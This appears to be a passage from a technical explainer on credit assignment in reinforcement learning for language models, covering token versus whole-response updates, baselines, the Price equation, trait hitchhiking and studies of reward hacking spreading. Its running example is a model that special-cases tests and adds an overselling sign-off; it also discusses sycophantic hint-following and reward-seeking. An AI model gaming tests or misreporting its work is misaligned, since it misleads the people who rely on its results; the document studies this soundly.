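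Mao and colleagues also trained tool-using agents with a method built on the theorem, cutting the text at the tags that mark tool calls. Its average score over ten benchmarks was 58.3 with Qwen2.5-7B and 55.3 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 56.5 and 51.1 for GRPO. But the method also samples several continuations from each cut and averages advantages over responses that share the same opening. These additions change the advantage estimate, and nothing in the theorem suggests that the cuts themselves raised the scores.

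### What the equivalence assumes

The exact match between the updates depends on several conditions:

- The only reward comes at the end. With rewards along the way, return-to-go differs from the total reward, so individual updates differ even though their averages still agree.
- There is no discount, which would have no counterpart inside a single action.
- The samples are fresh, meaning that the model being updated is the one that wrote them. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) uses the standard term "on-policy" for this. With older samples, Han and Hu show, one importance ratio per response and one ratio per token estimate the gradients of different objectives.
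- There is no clipping, which can drop a single token's update in one version and a whole response's in another.
- Both versions weight responses of different lengths equally. Some code divides each response's update by its number of tokens, and some does not.
- The baseline does not depend on the action it is used to judge.

Real training meets some of these conditions better than others. Almost all of it omits the discount. Keeping responses fresh is harder, because developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, as Lambert reports, and only the first step uses the same model that wrote the batch. Even at that first step, sampling and training usually run on different software, which can compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

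None of these departures follows from how an action is defined. Many developers who think of the response as one action still clip token by token.

### The coding example worked out

In the coding example, each of the three parts is a yes-or-no choice, so each can be treated as one action. Suppose the model includes each part with probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward model and $z$ is an adjustable number called the logit. Raising $z$ makes the part more likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if the part appears and $-p$ if it does not. There are five logits, because the probability of the hack depends on whether the plan is present, and the probability of the sign-off depends on whether the hack is present.

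The whole-response formulation multiplies the reward of each complete response by its derivative and averages over all eight possible responses. Only responses with a hack have a nonzero reward. Those with the plan have a combined probability of 0.12, and those without it 0.08. For the plan's logit, the average is

$$0.12 \times 0.8 - 0.08 \times 0.2 = 0.08.$$

The token and span formulations can give the same result through a different calculation. The plan has a probability of 0.2 and raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.6, so its gradient is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.08$.

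The gradient for the hack's logit is $0.12 \times 0.4 = 0.048$ after a plan and $0.08 \times 0.9 = 0.072$ without one. The second is larger mainly because responses without a plan are four times as common.

The expected update for the sign-off is exactly zero. Responses with a hack and a sign-off have probability 0.18, and responses with a hack but no sign-off have probability 0.02, so together they contribute $0.18 \times 0.1 - 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0$. Responses without a hack contribute nothing because their reward is zero.

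The next table also shows the variance of each gradient for a single sampled response. The last column uses the value of the text so far as the baseline. This value is 0.2 at the prompt, 0.6 or 0.1 before the hack, and 1 or 0 before the sign-off.

| Logit | Expected gradient | Variance, no baseline | Variance, baseline 0.2 | Variance, value of text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.080 | 0.0736 | 0.0480 | 0.0480 |
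| Hack after a plan | 0.048 | 0.0169 | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Hack without a plan | 0.072 | 0.0596 | 0.0366 | 0.0474 |
| Sign-off after a hack | 0 | 0.0180 | 0.0115 | 0 |
| Sign-off without a hack | 0 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.1681 | 0.1152 | 0.1065 |

The expected gradients are the same for every baseline in the table, whether the response is treated as one action, three actions or several hundred. On average, then, training reinforces the plan and the hack and leaves the sign-off unchanged. The plan makes the reward more likely, so reinforcing it is not a credit assignment error.

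The baseline that follows the text removes all the noise on the sign-off, which no constant baseline can do here. Its overall advantage is small, though, and it is worse than a flat 0.2 for the hack without a plan. In this example, a constant baseline of about 0.37 does better overall, bringing the total variance down to 0.102. The 0.37 comes from a formula that Han and Hu discuss, in which the best constant is an average of the rewards, weighted toward responses with larger gradients. They point out that long responses tend to have larger gradients and that length often correlates with reward, so the plain average reward may be far from the best baseline for language models.

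### Do longer actions reduce the noise?

Many people expect the update to be less noisy when a response has fewer actions. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Eric Jang*, 2026), the researcher Eric Jang gave this as the reason language-model training treats a response as one step. He said the variance of the gradient grows with the square of the number of steps, so splitting a response into many actions would increase it. Patel was puzzled, because the reward comes only at the end and the formula on the board seemed to add everything up anyway.

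Patel's doubt was justified. On 19 May 2026, Jang published the correction cited above, which withdrew the claim. Write $u_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$. The variance of the update is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(R \sum_{t=1}^{L} u_t\Bigr) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \operatorname{Var}(R u_t) + 2 \sum_{i<j} \operatorname{Cov}(R u_i, R u_j).$$

For a response of $L = 500$ tokens, the variance of the sum over tokens has 500 variance terms and 124,750 covariance terms. If the covariances were all positive and of similar size, the total would grow with the square of $L$. But $L$ is still 500 if a researcher treats the whole response as one action.

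#### Linear or quadratic growth

The quadratic case is a worst case that a pass-or-fail reward rules out. The token gradients by themselves are uncorrelated, because $u_j$ averages to zero given all the text before it. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* to argue that the variance of a policy gradient grows nearly linearly with the number of steps if the baseline is good and the return correlates only weakly with each single action.

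For a reward of 0 or 1 and a fixed baseline between 0 and 1, even those assumptions are unnecessary. The factor $(R-b)^2$ is never above 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl\|(R-b)\sum_t u_t\Bigr\|^2 \le \mathbb{E}\Bigl\|\sum_t u_t\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2.$$

The right-hand side grows in proportion to length as long as the typical size of a token's gradient does not grow with length. Some covariances can be large, but not all of them can. This is consistent with *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes noise that accumulates over a response like a random walk, since the variance of a random walk is proportional to the number of steps.

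Jang gave an example on the podcast of why even linear growth is a problem. Two equally strong players play 100 games of Go, each 300 moves long, and one wins 51 to 49 because of a single improved move. If we train on the winner's moves, that move is mixed in with thousands that carry no information about how to improve.

#### Rewards along the way

If some rewards come before the end of the response, the usual estimators differ, and the one that treats each token as an action is better. The whole-response update multiplies every token's gradient by the sum of all the rewards. The token update leaves out rewards that came before the token, which add only noise to its gradient. Jang called overlooking this the critical mistake in the original claim.

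Suppose each of 500 tokens has a reward that is pure noise with variance 1, independent of the text and of the other rewards, and each token's gradient also has variance 1. The whole-response update has a variance of $500 \times 500 = 250{,}000$. With return-to-go, the variance is $500 + 499 + \dots + 1 = 125{,}250$, about half as much. Both grow with the square of the length because a longer response has more tokens and a noisier total reward. Return-to-go is not always better, because the total reward can vary less than any part of it if late rewards cancel early ones.

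Even when single tokens have their own rewards, the two updates have the same mean. This case is also less common than it might seem, because good rewards for single tokens are hard to get. Jang notes that whether an answer is helpful, solves the problem or passes tests often depends on the whole answer, so laboratories end up scoring the whole answer.

#### What does reduce the noise

With a single final reward, longer actions therefore don't reduce variance by themselves. Five-token spans cut the number of actions in a 500-token response from 500 to 100, but the gradient for each span is the sum of five token gradients and has five times the variance. MA-RLHF may produce the "more stable policy gradient estimates" that Chai and colleagues claim, but the stability would have to come from its changed advantages.

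More samples and better baselines help. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO, which uses only a group average as its baseline, asymptotically performs as well as an algorithm with access to the true value function.

Li and colleagues used a different baseline at each token position, even though the reward still came only at the end. Each baseline is a weighted average of the group's rewards, with more weight on responses whose gradients have been larger up to that position. Computing those gradients exactly would take too much computation, so the method estimates their size from the token probabilities. With four responses per prompt, it matched the performance of groups of 32 and cut the number of generated tokens by more than 65%. Like GRPO's average, the practical version's baseline includes the response's own reward, which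 causes a small bias that shrinks as the group grows.

### The case for whole responses in 2024

The choice of action became a practical dispute when PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO can require four models in memory: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that much of PPO addresses problems that do not arise in preference training. They argued, for example, that modeling partial completions is unnecessary because only a complete response gets a real reward and adding a token changes the text in a fully predictable way. The token MDP therefore reduces to a bandit in which the whole response is one action.

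They tested this on the TL;DR summaries and the helpful and harmless conversations (HH), using Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared each model's output with a reference response. The win rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Method | Action | Baseline | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Response | Average of the other samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
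| REINFORCE | Response | Moving average of past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | Learned from the text so far | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Token | Learned from the text so far | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Ahmadian and colleagues took the results as confirmation that modeling the whole response is enough. In the most relevant comparison, between REINFORCE and the vanilla policy gradient, the win rates differ by only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. The derivation predicts a near tie like this. With 1,000 test prompts, the margin of error on each win rate is about 3 points. The two methods also used different baselines, so even a clear gap would not have isolated the effect of the choice of action.

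The larger gaps have other explanations. RLOO and REINFORCE both treat the response as one action, yet RLOO beat REINFORCE by 6 to 9 points with more samples and a better baseline. PPO and the vanilla policy gradient both treat tokens as actions, yet they were 20 points apart on Llama. Ahmadian and colleagues traced part of PPO's trouble to its advantage estimates, which rely more on the critic's predictions and less on the actual reward when the parameter $\lambda$ is lower. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. Clipping hardly mattered, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly. PPO's responses on Llama also averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, which suggests that something went wrong in that run.

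So the experiments are good evidence against PPO's critic, at least as people trained it in 2024, but they provide little evidence about the effect of action size. Later practice mostly dropped the critic too. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model made GRPO popular, and Zhou and colleagues describe a wave of successors that also do without a critic. Lambert notes that these methods usually compute one advantage per response and give it to every token. Yet GRPO, as most people implement it, kept PPO's separate importance ratio for each token, so its clipping treats each token as an action even though its advantage treats the whole response as one.

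## How reinforcement reaches text that did not earn the reward

Broadcasting gives every token of a response the same advantage, including tokens that had nothing to do with the response's success. In the coding example, however, the expected gradient for the sign-off is zero. Incidental text can still change during training because of sampling noise, a real influence on the reward, correlation with the text that earned the reward, or parameters that different texts share. Broadcasting contributes only to the sampling noise.

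### Sampling noise

With a baseline of 0.2, a hacked response has an advantage of 0.8, and broadcasting applies that 0.8 to the sign-off as well as to the hack. After a hack, the sign-off has a probability of 0.9. If it appears, the update moves its logit by $0.8 \times 0.1 = +0.08$, times the step size. If the model leaves it out, the update is $0.8 \times (-0.9) = -0.72$. The downward push is nine times as strong but happens one ninth as often, so the average is

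$$0.9 \times 0.08 - 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.$$

In a small batch the pushes don't cancel. Twenty responses to this prompt will contain about four hacks. With probability 0.66, all four hacked responses end with the sign-off, and the pushes add up to +0.32. With probability 0.29, exactly one of them lacks it, and the sum is −0.48. Most of these batches strengthen the sign-off a little, and a minority weaken it by more. The average push over $n$ hacked responses has a typical size of $0.24/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.12 for four responses and 0.024 for a hundred.

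These errors accumulate like a random walk. Over 100 batches, noise typically moves the logit about ten times as far as in one batch, whereas a steady push of the same size would move it 100 times as far. Noise also doesn't push consistently up or down, so a sign-off that spread through noise alone in one training run could just as well fade in the next. Exact token-level credit would remove this noise. The sign-off comes after the code that determined the reward, so its advantage is zero.

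### Openings that a whole group shares

Group baselines remove some of the noise without assigning credit to individual tokens. Suppose a developer samples $G$ responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage $A_i$, its reward minus the group's average. These advantages sum to zero. The advantages in RLOO and GRPO also sum to zero, because RLOO multiplies each $A_i$ by $G/(G-1)$ and GRPO divides each by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

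Now suppose all the responses begin with the same words. At each position in that opening, every response has the same preceding text and the same next token, so the gradient $u_t$ of the token's log-probability is also the same. The group's total contribution at that position is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, u_t = u_t \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i = 0.$$

This cancellation is exact in every batch, however small. If all eight responses in a group start with "Let me look at the tests", the update does not directly raise or lower the probability of that sentence. The cancellation fails if the code divides each response's update by its length, because the weights on the shared tokens then no longer sum to zero.

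Often only some of the responses share an opening. If $k$ of them do, the net weight on the opening is

$$\sum_{i \in S} (R_i - \bar R) = k\,(\bar R_S - \bar R),$$

where $S$ is the set of responses that share it, $\bar R_S$ is their average reward and $\bar R$ is the average for the whole group. Take eight responses with two successful hacks, so that $\bar R = 0.25$. If four of the eight open with an identically worded plan and both hacks are among those four, the plan's net weight is $4 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 1$. If only one of the hacks is among them, the net weight is zero.

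So for text that several samples share, broadcasting in effect compares the responses that contain it with the rest of the group. This is a crude form of token-level credit that needs no extra computation. But the responses soon diverge, and once each has its own wording, $k$ is 1 and every later token gets the full advantage of its response. This exact cancellation does not apply to a sign-off at the end of a long response, even if its words are the same in every sample, because the text before it differs.

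### Influence and correlation

Training reinforces the plan to special-case the tests because the plan makes a hack more likely. Exact token-level credit would give the plan an advantage of $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ when it appears and give its absence an advantage of $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$. The expected gradient is 0.08, the same as with broadcasting, so more precise credit reduces the noise without weakening the reinforcement.

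Training would also reinforce an innocent step, such as reading the test file before starting, if that step made special-casing more likely. The strength of this effect depends on how the model currently behaves. If the model hacks 95% of the time after a plan and 90% of the time without one, the plan raises the expected reward by only 0.05, so training barely reinforces it.

The sign-off has no influence on the reward, and its frequency rises anyway. It follows 90% of hacks and 50% of other responses, so if the model hacks with probability $h$, the overall frequency of the sign-off is

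$$0.9h + 0.5(1-h) = 0.5 + 0.4h.$$

Before training, the share of responses that are hacks is $h = 0.2$, and the frequency of sign-offs is 0.58. That frequency rises to 0.70 when half of the responses are hacks and approaches 0.9 as hacking becomes universal. It rises only because training makes hacks more common and the model usually writes a sign-off when it hacks, not because training reinforces the choice to write one.

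Counting sign-offs separately after hacks and after honest code is a simple way to check whether the reward taught the model to oversell its work, as a comparison of transcripts from before and after training might suggest. If the rates are still 0.9 after hacks and 0.5 after honest code, the overall increase in sign-offs comes entirely from their correlation with hacks. If the rate after honest code has also risen, that correlation doesn't explain the whole increase.

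### Shared parameters

One possible explanation for such a rise is that a real model's logits, unlike the five in the example, are not independent. A language model computes every token probability from the same parameters, so an update on one text also changes the probabilities of others.

Suppose the example has one more parameter, $\phi$, which is added to both hack logits and both sign-off logits and represents a general tendency to present work as better than it is. The gradient for $\phi$ is the sum of the gradients for those four logits, $0.048 + 0.072 + 0 + 0 = 0.12$, and all of it comes from the hack. But when the update raises $\phi$, the sign-off also becomes more likely, even after honest code. Exact token-level credit would not prevent this, because the hack's tokens did earn the reward.

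In a real model, an update with advantage $A$ on token $y$ after text $s$ changes the log-probability of another token $y'$ after text $s'$ by approximately

$$\alpha A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid s').$$

Reinforcing one token makes the other more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. The credential guessing that Anthropic found in Claude Fable 5.1 probably spread between environments in this way.

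Of the four routes, exact token-level credit would close only the first in this table:

| Route | Effect in the coding example | Would exact token-level credit remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The sign-off's logit moves up or down at random | Yes, for text that cannot affect the reward |
| Real influence | The plan becomes more likely because it leads to hacks | No |
| Correlation | The sign-off's frequency rises from 0.58 toward 0.9 as hacking spreads | No |
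| Shared parameters | The sign-off becomes more likely even after honest code | No |

### The Price equation

An exact formula gives the combined effect of all four routes on any property of a model's output. George Price published it in 1970 to describe natural selection, where it gives the change in a trait's average from parents to offspring. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same formula for a model in training.

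Let $s(x,y)$ be a trait score, such as 1 if the response contains a sign-off and 0 if it does not. The trait level $T$ is the average score over the model's responses. Let $w(x,y)$ be the probability of a response after the update divided by its probability before. In biology $w$ would be relative fitness, and here it is an importance ratio. Weighting the old responses by $w$ gives the new distribution, so the new trait level is the old average of $w s$. The old average of $w$ itself is 1, because the new probabilities must sum to 1. Hence

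$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(w, s),$$

with all averages taken over the old model's responses. A trait becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability.

Suppose one update multiplies the probability of each response by $1 + 0.625\,(R - 0.2)$. Hacked responses become 1.5 times as likely and all others 0.875 times as likely, so the hack rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The new frequency of the sign-off is $1.5 \times 0.18 + 0.875 \times 0.40 = 0.62$, a gain of 0.04. The covariance between the reward and the sign-off is $0.18 - 0.2 \times 0.58 = 0.064$, and multiplying it by 0.625 also gives 0.04. For an update this simple, a trait's covariance with the reward determines how fast the trait spreads, whether or not the trait affects the reward.

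If the score of a given text can change during training, the equation has a second term, $\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta s]$. This term matters for traits that researchers measure inside the model, because the same text may produce different internal activity after an update. The term is zero for traits of the text itself, such as whether it contains a sign-off, because training doesn't change how a given text scores on them.

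The equation is an identity that holds for any update, as long as the new model gives no probability to responses that the old one could not produce. It therefore cannot show why a response gained probability. Noise, influence, correlation and shared parameters all affect $w$. Calculating $w$ also requires the updated model, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting.

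### Trait hitchhiking

Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the growth or decline of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

#### A policy small enough to enumerate

The researchers' first test used a table of logits instead of a language model, with one logit for each of 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. Each prompt-action pair had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some pairs also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality and how common the trait was at the start. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates with five random seeds per setting.

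The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when the correlation was negative, while the reward followed the same path in every setting. Nothing in the table is shared between prompts, and an action is a single unit, so the trait could not affect the reward or spread through common parameters. This makes the result a very clean demonstration of the correlation route. The match between the Price equation and the measured trait level is less informative, because both can be calculated exactly in a table and must agree.

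#### Following a user's hint

The second test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as $(36+22) \times 6$ with four options. In five conditions, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "Another person suggested D." The hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no hints. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three seeds, and each run had 100 updates, each on 16 new questions with eight responses per question. Training used no importance-ratio clipping and no KL penalty.

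To measure sycophancy, the researchers showed each model 512 further questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Hints correct in training | Seeds that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
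|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without hints learned the arithmetic and answered 99% of the evaluation questions correctly when no hint was shown. In every condition, the Price equation's estimate of the change in sycophancy, averaged over seeds, was within 0.016 of the measured change. Since the Price equation is an identity, this agreement confirms that about a thousand responses per prompt version are enough to estimate the covariance at each update.

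Hint-following is probably not a hitchhiker in the same sense as floppy ears. Copying a hint that is right 90% of the time succeeds far more often than guessing among four options, which succeeds 25% of the time. Copying was an effective way to earn reward in exactly the three conditions where it sometimes became the dominant behavior, so it was more like the plan in the coding example than the sign-off. Rewarding the model for copying correct hints in training then affected how it treated wrong hints in the evaluation, which requires shared parameters. The definition of hitchhiking covers both the copying in training and its effect on wrong hints, because it requires only that the reward not explicitly target the trait.

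Chance also had a large effect. When 75% or 90% of hints were correct, two of the three seeds ended up following almost every wrong hint and the third did not, although the reward was the same. The seeds differed in their questions, hints and sampled responses, and three seeds per condition are too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur.

#### Features inside the model

In the last test, Soubki and colleagues tracked traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as it trained on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each active on relatively few tokens. Of the 32,768 features at layer 12, they followed 15: the five with the strongest positive correlation with correct answers before training, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost no correlation.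 They trained only the layers above layer 12, so a given text always produced the same feature scores and the second term of the Price equation was zero.

Over 20 updates and three runs, the positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, although accuracy continued to improve. The features with no initial correlation stayed near their starting levels overall. This result is more informative than the close fit of the Price estimates (a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes), because the mathematics did not guarantee that a correlation measured once, before training, would predict the direction of later change.

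The study does not establish that the features were incidental. The researchers did not identify what any of them represented, and a feature that correlates with correct answers may help the model produce them. They also scored each response by the feature's highest activity on any token. A longer response has more chances of a high maximum, so a change in length alone could have moved some of the scores.

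### When prompts share a wrong answer

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated the effect of shared parameters much more precisely. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. With only 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly and, in most experiments, eliminate sampling noise by training on the exact expected gradient.

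For each prompt, the automatic checker accepted the correct answer and one specific wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the number of errors per prompt fixed. They measured the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was about 0.13 in the base model.

#### Why sharing works in both directions

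A simple argument predicts that training should leave the hack fraction unchanged. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ gives two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt the relative odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\, \exp\left(\frac{r - r'}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the rewards of the two answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay as they were. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and the accepted wrong answer 0.1, the ratio remains four to one however strongly training favors accepted answers.

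Actual training takes gradient steps on shared parameters, and those steps change the ratio. Suppose every prompt has the same pass rate $V$ and the model is equally likely to give a certain wrong answer to any of them. A prompt that accepts the wrong answer gives it an advantage of $1 - V$, and a prompt that rejects it gives it $-V$. If a fraction $u$ of the prompts accept it and an update on one prompt carries over equally to all others, the average push is proportional to

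$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

With a pass rate of 0.5, training amplifies a wrong answer that is accepted on three quarters of the prompts and suppresses one that is accepted on a single prompt. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, it suppresses both. Li and colleagues derive a more general version that allows unequal probabilities and unequal carry-over. They caution that it covers only one part of the interaction between prompts and that other parts are about as large.

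#### What happened in training

In the main experiment, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, and 97% of answers were correct. When one wrong answer worked on all prompts, the hack fraction ended at an average of 0.160, and 84% of answers were correct. The ten seeds behind that average ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and half of them finished below the base model. Amplification was much clearer with GRPO on sampled answers, where the hack fraction rose by 0.66 for the universal wrong answer and fell by 0.10 for the single-prompt one.

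The researchers then gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer, so that training on one prompt could not affect another. The link between the hack fraction and the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer disappeared. With the universal wrong answer, the separate copies reached 96% accuracy and hacked less than the base model, because ordinary gradient steps favor whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more probable, which here was usually the correct one. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

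How sharing parameters across prompts affects a wrong answer depends on how much of the model's tendency to give that answer falls on prompts where the checker accepts it, rather than simply on the number of such prompts. In the main experiment, earlier training had taught the base model to give each wrong answer mostly on the prompts where the checker accepted it. As a control, Li and colleagues took a base model that gave one wrong answer about equally often on all prompts and changed only the checker. Sharing parameters then suppressed that answer, relative to a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, even when the checker accepted it on half the prompts.

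A wrong answer accepted on one prompt declined in all ten seeds at the three smallest learning rates and grew in all ten at the two largest. Policies with separate parameters showed the same pattern, so parameter sharing did not cause the reversal. Sharing reliably made widely accepted errors do better than narrowly accepted ones, but whether either ended above its starting level depended on the learning rate.

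#### The KL test

A KL penalty pulled the model back toward the unchanged ratio, as expected. For wrong answers that worked on only one prompt, raising the penalty's strength to 0.3 moved the change in the hack fraction from −0.104 to zero. But accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, partly because the penalty had removed a beneficial change. The penalty must also have held down the pass rate, because with the base model's mix of right and wrong answers, accuracy would still be about 87% if the checker accepted everything.

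The penalty thus preserves the reference model's mix of honest and hacked successes. This helps if training without the penalty would have made the mix worse and hurts if it would have made the mix better.

#### From multiplication to coding agents

An edit that disables the tests works on every coding task, while a hard-coded answer works on only one. If these results carry over to language models, they suggest that training should favor the edit. Li and colleagues offer a similar contrast as a possible reason why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies reward hacking, but they have not tested it on a large model. Their setting also leaves out an important case, the habit of hard-coding whatever the visible tests expect. This habit works on many tasks but produces different text for each, whereas a shared error in the multiplication experiment was always the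 same two-digit string.

### Which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common or less common. The framework is meant to quantify arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

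The LessWrong post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training environments make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that.

A rough calculation makes the hypothesis plausible. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 updates and spreads them evenly across the training environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances of being reinforced if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

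In the toy model behind *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

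In the discussion under *Physics of RL*, one commenter wrote that reward-seeking wins out if it transfers between environments better than the model can learn skills specific to each one. Another replied that arithmetic probably generalizes well too and is not reward-seeking. Training on varied environments therefore does not by itself favor reward-seeking over other widely useful abilities, including those developers want. Reward-seeking has a particular advantage where the measurements are flawed, because a reward-seeking model can exploit a different flaw in each environment, while a skill such as arithmetic earns reward only where the task calls for it.

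## Estimating credit for single tokens and spans

Exact credit was easy to state in the coding example because the probabilities were given. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, so a developer who wants finer credit than broadcasting provides has to estimate it. The token formulation defines the quantity to estimate. Zhang's survey collects 56 methods for assigning credit, from papers published between January 2024 and July 2026.

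### Token advantages add up

The advantage of a token is $A_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$, where $V(s_t)$ is the value of the text so far and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected reward once the model has also written $y_t$. Suppose that the only reward comes at the end and that nothing outside the model is random. Writing $y_t$ then leads to exactly one next state, so $Q(s_t, y_t) = V(s_{t+1})$ and

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

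For the last token, the actual reward takes the place of $V(s_{t+1})$. A token's credit is therefore the change in expected reward from just before the token to just after it. In the sum over all tokens, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L} A_t = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the whole response. The same cancellation works within a span, so a span's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it. The values in the coding example give these advantages:

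| Response | Plan or no plan | Hack or no hack | Sign-off or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, hack | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plan, no hack | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| No plan, hack | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| No plan, no hack | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Broadcasting does not overcount credit on average, even though it gives 0.8 to each of the three parts of the first response, for a total of 2.4 instead of 0.8. After a plan, the broadcast advantage is 0.8 in the 60% of cases where a hack follows and −0.2 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.4. The hack's 0.8 includes the 0.4 that was already expected after the plan. This 0.4 is the same whether or not the hack follows, so it acts as a baseline and averages out of the update.

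Exact credit reduces noise instead. The total variance of the update over the example's five logits is 0.115 with broadcasting and a flat baseline of 0.2. Exact credit lowers it to 0.073, a little over a third less.

When something outside the model is random, the token advantages add up to the whole-response advantage minus the effect of that randomness. Suppose an agent runs its tests and the test server crashes, which lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0. The token advantages exclude that drop because no token caused it.

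### Learned value functions

PPO's critic estimates $V$ at every token. From these estimates, written $\hat V$, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) first computes the surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t),$$

and then adds up the current and later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

With a perfect critic and no discount, $\delta_t$ is exactly the token's advantage. The later surprises average zero and only add noise, so $\lambda = 0$ would be the best choice. Real critics make errors. Let $e_t = \hat V(s_t) - V(s_t)$ be the error at step $t$, with no error after the end of the response. With $\gamma = 1$, the average estimate for a given token is

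$$A_t - e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{m \ge 1} \lambda^{m-1}\, \mathbb{E}[e_{t+m}].$$

The term $-e_t$ adds no bias because it does not depend on the token and so acts as a baseline. The last term does depend on the token, so if the critic overestimates the value of the texts that a certain word leads to, training reinforces that word more than it should. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias, but each token's estimate then includes all the noise from the rest of the response.

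With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on a surprise halves about every 14 tokens. Suppose the plan to special-case tests ends 150 tokens before the hack and doesn't change the critic's prediction, which stays at 0.2 until the hack is complete and is 1 afterwards. The plan then gets $0.8 \times 0.95^{150}$, or about 0.0004, instead of 0.4. A token ten places before the hack gets 0.48, regardless of its content. With $\lambda = 1$ and a critic that predicts 0.2 everywhere, GAE is the same as broadcasting.

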